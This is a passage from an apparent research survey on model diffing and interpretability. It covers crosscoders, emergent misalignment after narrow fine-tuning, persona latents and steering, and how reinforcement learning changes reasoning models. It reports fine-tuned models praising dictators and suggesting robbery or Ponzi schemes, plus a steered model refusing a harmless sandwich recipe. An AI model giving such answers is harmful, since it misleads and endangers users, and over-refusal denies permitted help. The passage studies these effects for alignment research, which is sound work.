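For the model with false baking facts, steering the base model with the main latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The results were weaker for the cat preference. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it made the base model enthusiastic about animals in general. In the secret-word game, steering produced riddles and hints but not the word itself, "gold". The researchers found the word only in the texts that activated the latent most.

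Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to check for false discoveries. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to reconstruct. Comparing two models that differ in many small, unimportant ways would be a harder test. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have. Leaving it out gave similar latents in the two cases the researchers tried. A language model that graded the results rated Delta-Crosscoder about as informative as the Activation Difference Lens on most tasks and less informative on the cat preference. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is that it provides latents researchers can test one by one.

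### Models with different designs

A crosscoder can compare two models even if their neurons don't match and their layers differ in width. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this to compare models from different developers. Since the models split text into different tokens, they first matched up corresponding stretches of text. They then reserved 5 percent of the dictionary's latents in advance for each model, giving those latents no direction in the other model, and left the rest shared.

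Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering Qwen toward it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer where the model normally refused. A Llama latent similarly controlled claims of American superiority. Neither latent had much effect when the researchers translated it into the other model's activity. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a GPT-OSS-20B latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the protected text instead of reciting it.

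The researchers expected the political latents from earlier work but had not known about the copyright mechanism, which makes it the better example of discovery. Most of the model-specific latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behavior. The dictionary has the same number of places for each model, whether or not there are enough real differences to fill them. In simulations with known concepts, dividing the dictionary this way recovered more of the concepts that were specific to one model but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to generate candidates that researchers then test by steering.

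The results also vary between runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American one four times, and narrower latents on topics such as Taiwan only two or three times. When a latent is specific to Qwen, Llama may still have the concept, but it has no directly corresponding direction for it. When the researchers used the method to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions, they found mirrored latents like those that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen, with similar concepts appearing as specific to each model.

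## Narrow fine-tuning that makes models broadly misaligned

Minder and colleagues could tell from a model's activity that it had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such models can also give harmful answers on subjects their fine-tuning never covered. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

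Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept garbled text out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 chosen in advance. When the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, and what it implies about its author seems to matter.

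In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned. Because a reward doesn't show the model an answer to imitate, the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

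### A direction that several models share

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause of misalignment in models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets. They used LoRA to fine-tune copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. For each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activity on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The directions from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Adding such a direction to the original model's activity made it misaligned. The researchers also removed the direction by subtracting each activity vector's component along it. Removing the layer 24 direction from every layer lowered one model's misalignment rate from 17 to 0.25 percent, while removing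 it only at layer 24 lowered the rate to 4 percent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 78 and 90 percent.

These models all started from the same weights, so the result shows that different training data can push one model the same way, not that unrelated models share a direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement also depends on the kind of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent.

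The format of the training data may explain part of this difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code with the same content, fine-tuning on it caused much less misalignment. There is therefore good evidence for the shared direction in datasets that look like ordinary requests for advice, but it is not a general direction for misalignment.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used a sparse dictionary to find directions with a recognizable meaning:

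1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle-layer activity of GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, while limiting incoherent answers to 10 percent.
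4. They examined the texts that activated these ten latents most.

The strongest latent, which the researchers call the toxic persona latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards by giving the model a persona. Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code but worked less well after training on bad legal information.

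Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. Steering with one of these produced factual errors, while steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors. Misalignment in these models is therefore a mixture of behaviors that depends on the training data.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training. Making a malicious or sarcastic character more active raises the probability of bad car advice, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning. Such a character also behaves badly in other conversations, so the change spreads. Consistent with this explanation, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in o3-mini's written reasoning after training on bad answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona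 Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and the web documents that matched these latents were often about villains and domination.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens other latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes one that is most active at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that could restore good behavior this way caused little misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model.

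A small amount of good data quickly reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, the misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Data from another field may therefore mainly suppress the broad misalignment and leave more of the insecure-code training in place.

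The toxic persona latent could also serve as an early warning sign. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's activity to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They computed this correlation on groups of up to 20 prompts and at the layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers to a single prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activity before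 the narrow fine-tuning can predict alignment scores afterward.

When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, distance and harmfulness had almost no correlation on average, though correlations for individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the two cases should look more alike. The difference is good evidence against a complete switch, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. Fine-tuning could make a harmful character more active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, whereas an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt.

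### A persona subspace that precedes the fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues found their direction in models that were already misaligned, and Wang and colleagues used misaligned models to choose their latents. Nadaf instead extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model writes an answer after a neutral instruction.
2. It then processes the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
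3. Subtracting the average activity on the answer in the second case from that in the first gives a difference. The words are identical, so the difference reflects what the model has been told about the writer.
4. After repeating this for 12 prompts in a field, Nadaf keeps the four directions that account for most of the differences. They span a four-dimensional subspace.

The subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008. Nadaf built similar subspaces for writing style, and the shared persona directions lay mostly outside the shared style directions. The model had already been through instruction and safety training, so the result does not show whether pre-training or this later training created the subspace.

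Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activity at three layers throughout harmful fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

h → h − UUᵀh

In a separate test, he added the subspace's directions to the model that had never had harmful fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
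| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed, after taking out its overlap with the assistant direction | 0.0% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, in increasing doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any dose.

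The persona subspace partly overlaps with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character (average cosine similarity 0.565), so removing the subspace might have worked by changing assistant behavior in general. To test this, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the experiment. The model still gave no misaligned answers, as the fourth row of the table shows.

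Adding the directions tests whether they can produce misalignment without the fine-tuning (sufficiency), and removing the subspace tests whether misalignment can develop without it (necessity). Neither result implies the other. A direction can be sufficient even if fine-tuned models normally become misaligned through a different mechanism, and a necessary direction may have no effect on its own.

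The answer can also depend on when one removes the subspace. In a model that was already misaligned, removing it while the model wrote its answers eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. The subspace thus appears necessary for misalignment to develop in this setup, but a trained model may have other ways to express misalignment. Removing the subspace from the weight updates during training, but not from the model's activity, had almost no effect (26.6 percent, compared with 26.7). Changes elsewhere in the weights could still produce activity in the subspace.

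The model in the removal experiment also failed to learn the harmful advice it was trained on, which is a serious weakness. Nadaf's score for the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a reckless adviser at all, in which case it had no narrow behavior to generalize. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same intervention, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence because the scoring uses the same alignment scale as the main result. The random control matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they carry, so a subspace matched on both would be a fairer comparison.

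### Shared attention heads

Fine-tuned models can share a misalignment direction but produce it with different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tests this in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each fine-tune, the researchers computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activity at layer 23 moved along that direction.

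Three of the 368 heads they tested were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number shared by all three would be about 0.001. But the models started with the same weights and trained on similar kinds of data, so some overlap is unsurprising.

The researchers next replaced the outputs of each model's own top five heads with those of the original model:

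| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the selected heads didn't make the answers less coherent. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another, the moved outputs recovered on average between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the second model's own heads. They measured the effect by how strongly the model preferred prepared misaligned answers to aligned ones.

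The final tests used only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in the replacement experiment, and did not map how the heads connect to each other or to the MLPs. The results are stronger evidence of shared components than of a shared circuit, and the medical model in particular must also rely on other parts.

### Where in the text the behavior arises

Misalignment could arise while a model processes the prompt or later, while it chooses the words of its answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the KV caches of an original model and a fine-tuned one. The KV cache stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse. Each model then wrote an answer with its own weights, using the other model's cache.

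The experiment covered 12 kinds of fine-tuning on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Habits such as always answering in German usually transferred with the cache. New skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not, so they depend more on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

The misalignment depended largely on the keys and values that the fine-tuned model cached. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice, and the original model never did. The original model reached 4.8 percent when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. This effect can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the fine-tuned model also processed each new word of the answer and supplied its keys and values. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's cache removed most of its misalignment.

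Loos and Eberle extended the copied part of the cache one token at a time to see which positions matter, and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with those of the two models. The user's question mostly made little difference, while the largest shifts came at a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, especially the last token before the answer. These tokens are the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach a behavior to them whatever the topic. OpenAI's assistant latent is also most active where the reply begins.

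This partly explains why narrow fine-tuning has broad effects, since a change at a template token can affect any conversation that uses the template. It doesn't explain why the change produces general malice rather than just bad medical advice. The low misalignment rates also make differences hard to measure. Models relied less on the cache when the researchers used higher learning rates or trained all the weights.

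### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that both misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed.

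The researchers then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model no longer seemed immune to further bad data and became misaligned again when training returned to risky advice. Their abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappears with this correction, but in their results the model still realigns soon after training on safe advice begins.

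As Nadaf points out, the difference in length was in data that Rao and colleagues generated for their own experiment, so it is not evidence that earlier datasets had the same flaw. But the finding does show that fast realignment doesn't imply lasting protection. OpenAI's result with 120 to 140 good examples still measures how quickly the behavior can change, but a model that has stopped giving harmful answers may easily start again.

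Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce a sudden turn in the LoRA weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. They compared the direction of weight changes before and after each checkpoint and found that the similarity rose and fell throughout training, with no consistent relation to the model's behavior. This weakens the claim that misalignment begins with a distinct transition in the weights, but the steering and ablation results do not depend on such a transition.

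How often the effect occurs is less certain. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models. Nadaf's own models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after fine-tuning on the same code framed as educational. Betley and colleagues found the reverse, so Nadaf's result weakens the case that the implied intent of the data determines the outcome in every model.

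The objections limit how widely the effect applies and how long a repair lasts, but they do not explain the intervention results. In several models, changing a few selected directions or heads altered misalignment far more than changing random ones. Differences in answer length between training sets cannot explain that contrast, because both kinds of change were made to the same trained model. The interventions do not show why fine-tuning uses these directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a misaligned persona, the intent that the data implies, and properties of the training process. These explanations have been studied in different training setups, so it is hard to test them against one another.

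## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers mainly train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or by distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger model. Both methods can greatly raise math scores.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms or selects ones the base model already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence for both views. In some studies, the base model caught up with the trained one when both got many attempts at each problem. In another, the trained model found solutions that the base model never produced.

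### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and try something else. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the distilled model and its base model on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the general average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

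Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The direction therefore existed before reasoning training, but only the trained model converts it into backtracking.

The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was often active when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, though less than the direction did. Because this model learned by distillation, the experiment does not directly test reinforcement learning.

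### Steering base models into reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two kinds of training in nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they built a hybrid:

1. A sparse autoencoder with very few latents sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
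2. For each category, the researchers train a steering direction that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token.
3. The base model then writes an answer. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's activity determines the category, and the researchers add that category's direction to the base model's activity.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

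gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
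| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

Across three math benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and 11 percent for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

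The hybrids for the reinforcement learning models steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens, so they did not simply copy the reasoning model's answers. But the reasoning model still determined where to steer and which category to use, and the researchers trained the steering directions on its choices. The result shows that a small intervention can make the base model behave this way, but not that the base model already had each mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could also mean they failed to find good steering directions.

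Ward and colleagues studied one of the nine pairs, and that pair's hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible if distillation built new circuits that read a direction the model already had.

### Small changes to the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same, as one might expect if reinforcement learning mostly reuses what is already in the model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86.0 percent of its weights did not change.

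The researchers then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. In the run on math problems, the new model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, and the original scored 69.8 percent. This does not yet reduce the compute needed for training, because the researchers have to finish the first run to know which weights to update.

The updates are sparse partly because many changes are too small to register. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes are lost to rounding. The researchers also counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change. They suspect that the sparsity comes mainly from training on text close to what the model would write anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers also produced sparse updates.

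Sparse updates don't rule out new mechanisms. Five percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, nearly 900 times as many as in the whole network where Power and colleagues discovered grokking. The changes were spread over all the layers, and the update matrices had almost full rank. But full rank doesn't require many changes, since a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have full rank with nonzero entries only on its diagonal.

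Ward, Riechers and Shai provide a stronger argument for small changes. They trained a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and it recovered 73 to 90 percent of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

### What changed in the MLPs

Counting changed weights does not show what the changes do. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, developed a way to isolate the changes in a model's MLPs. In each layer, they keep the base model's MLP fixed and train a sparse set of features beside it, so that

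reasoning model's MLP(x) ≈ base model's MLP(x) + adapter features(x)

Everything else, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. Every adapter feature describes part of the difference between the two models, whereas a crosscoder has to describe everything in both.

The case studies compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A language model sorted the adapter's 229,000 features by the texts that activated them. About 48 percent looked like ordinary language features, and 37 percent concerned technical content in math, science or code. Only 9 percent were related to distinctive reasoning behavior, such as revisiting an assumption. Compared with the other two groups, these features had a much larger effect on answer length relative to their effect on accuracy.

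Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 5,623 features, about 2.5 percent of the total. Most of these directly promote such words. The other 811 respond to the chat template, where Loos and Eberle also found large effects of narrow fine-tuning. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 percent on the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition.

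In one example, the model wrote "Wait" after finding the right answer, 70. The researchers found no adapter feature that checked the answer or represented doubt. The hesitation features drew mostly on the base model's representations, which is consistent with the backtracking direction in Llama. The base model's MLPs might still do some checking, and the method does not explain changes in attention.

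### Formatting and reasoning

A model can also score higher because it presents its answers differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from better reasoning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each latent meant the same thing throughout training. The latents that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

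The researchers then added the directions of these latents to the starting model, without training it:

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Required format used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Starting model with directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

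Most of the gain from short training was therefore in formatting, and steering could reproduce it. Longer training also raised accuracy in any format, from 0.300 for the starting model to 0.408 after 2,000 further steps.

Du and colleagues also identified a set of latents involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Removing a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one point. But when the researchers held the arithmetic latents at a fixed level in the starting model, accuracy rose by 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34.

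These latents stayed active while the trained model wrote its solution but faded in the starting model. Training may have added or strengthened whatever keeps them active, and a fixed push cannot replace that. The dictionary also left about half the variance in the activity unexplained, so it could have missed something important.

Experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) show that a model's score can rise sharply just because it finishes more of its answers. In thinking mode, this model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. It reached the token limit on 93.3 percent of its MATH-500 attempts, and every answer it finished was right. Editing 2.46 percent of its weights raised its score from 6.7 to 51.4 percent, mostly by stopping the repetition.

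Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, got a similar improvement by training at most 139,750 weights, and found that adding three fixed vectors to the model's activations could match such an edit. None of these changes used reinforcement learning. *Steering Out of the Loop* (2026) compares such an edit with a majority vote over four answers from the unedited model with thinking turned off. The vote scored higher on MATH-500 (56.1 versus 51.7 percent), but the edit scored higher on another math test.

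### Solving a problem once in 64 attempts

A common argument for selection uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Qu (2026) summarizes the best-known result, from Yue and colleagues, in *Primitives and Paths*. Models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up when both are allowed many attempts. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It was right on 23.5 percent of single attempts, so most of these problems were already well within its ability.

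If a model solves a problem within many attempts, that does not prove it had the mechanism before reinforcement learning. A right answer can come from a guess or from faulty reasoning. On a task with 11 possible answers, random guessing gives a pass@64 of 99.8 percent. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, but faulty reasoning can still produce the right one.

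Even a fully correct solution shows only that the model gives every step some probability. A model that chooses the right operation with probability one half at each of five steps would succeed about 3 percent of the time, and its pass@64 would be about 87 percent. Training could raise the single-attempt rate to nearly 100 percent by building a circuit that computes which operation is needed or by strengthening one that already exists. Pass@k would not distinguish between the two.

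Failure within 64 attempts is also weak evidence that an ability is missing. Qu trained small models on two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

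After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none of the problems, but Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6 percent on a single attempt. Qu found that before this training, Gemma had occasionally solved 6 of 2,000 training problems, which apparently gave the training some correct answers to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning can also raise pass@k. After Qu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 300 worked examples of combined operations, its pass@64 was 53.3 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 97.1 percent. Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this gain, because the grading program also checked every intermediate string.

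### Selecting a strategy

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model had before reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, so working forward suits them. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, so it suits them to undo the operations one by one.

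The supervised examples used the forward strategy, the backward strategy, or a random mixture of the two, and had 2 to 5 steps. The table shows accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps:

| Strategies in the supervised examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
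| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

At first, the model with both strategies chose between them at random, but within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning it used the suitable one for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and conclude that it was the largest source of improvement. They saw no new strategies emerge, and models that had learned only one strategy never mastered the other kind of problem.

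Their table suggests that getting better at carrying out a strategy mattered at least as much as choosing the right one. Before reinforcement learning, the forward model solved 97.1 percent of the problems suited to its strategy, and the backward model solved 38.9 percent of those suited to its own. A model that always chose the right strategy but was no better at carrying it out would score about 68 percent. The other 28 points would have to come from better execution, which required training on harder problems.

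Reinforcement learning may form something new in the network even when no new strategies appear in the text, because the model also needs a mechanism for selecting a strategy. Before reinforcement learning, the model's behavior showed no link between the kind of problem and the strategy it used, but afterward it did. The researchers classified the written solutions and did not look inside the model, so they cannot tell whether training created this link or strengthened a faint one.

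In another experiment, the model had to chain several problems together. Reinforcement learning improved its performance only if the supervised examples had included some two-part chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a study by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills they had only practiced separately. Qu's results may explain the conflict, since reinforcement learning can work only if the model occasionally succeeds by chance.

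### Tic-tac-toe and the limits of probes

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list every position. After training, the models chose a best move 27 to 76 percent of the time. Before training, they did so 0.4 to 8.0 percent of the time, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format.

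Before reinforcement learning, probes on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B already identified with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less accurate for concepts such as a threat that the player must block, and training did not improve their accuracy. But it changed how prominent each feature was. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became much more prominent, and whose turn it was became less so. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning reorganized the features without adding or removing information about these concepts.

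This is weaker evidence against new mechanisms than it may seem. The prompt describes the whole board, so a model can learn to choose better moves by using that information in a new way, without representing anything new about the position. The reorganized features also may not be what improved the model's play. When the researchers steered the model along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was, its moves did not change.

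Activation patching located the decision much later. For 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, copying activity at layer 25 of 28 from one board to the other made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The probes and patches covered only the end of the prompt, so they could have missed computation that happens while the model writes its reasoning.

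Most models in these experiments were small, and many training runs were short. Venhoff and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that hybrids for the larger distilled models recovered more of the gap than those for the smaller ones, perhaps because larger base models have more of the needed mechanisms. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablations gave clear results only in the smallest. Mukherjee and colleagues showed how many weights changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, but not what the changes do.

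## How far the methods can be trusted

Three teams gave three different explanations of how small networks compose permutations, each with evidence that seemed to fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how often an explanation that passes the usual checks is the only one that does, using networks small enough that the possible explanations could be enumerated.

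### Many explanations for one network

One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers kept one part of the network at a time, removed the rest, and checked whether the remaining circuit still computed XOR. 85 different circuits did so perfectly.

They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, if a neuron's activity is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if "on" means above 1.5. Choices like this gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

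The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and used patching to look for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it. Larger networks had more explanations, and preferring the simplest still left more than one.

XOR has only four inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than modular addition, where an explanation has to fit the logits for thousands of pairs. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. But extra constraints did not prevent the rival explanations of modular addition, and the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

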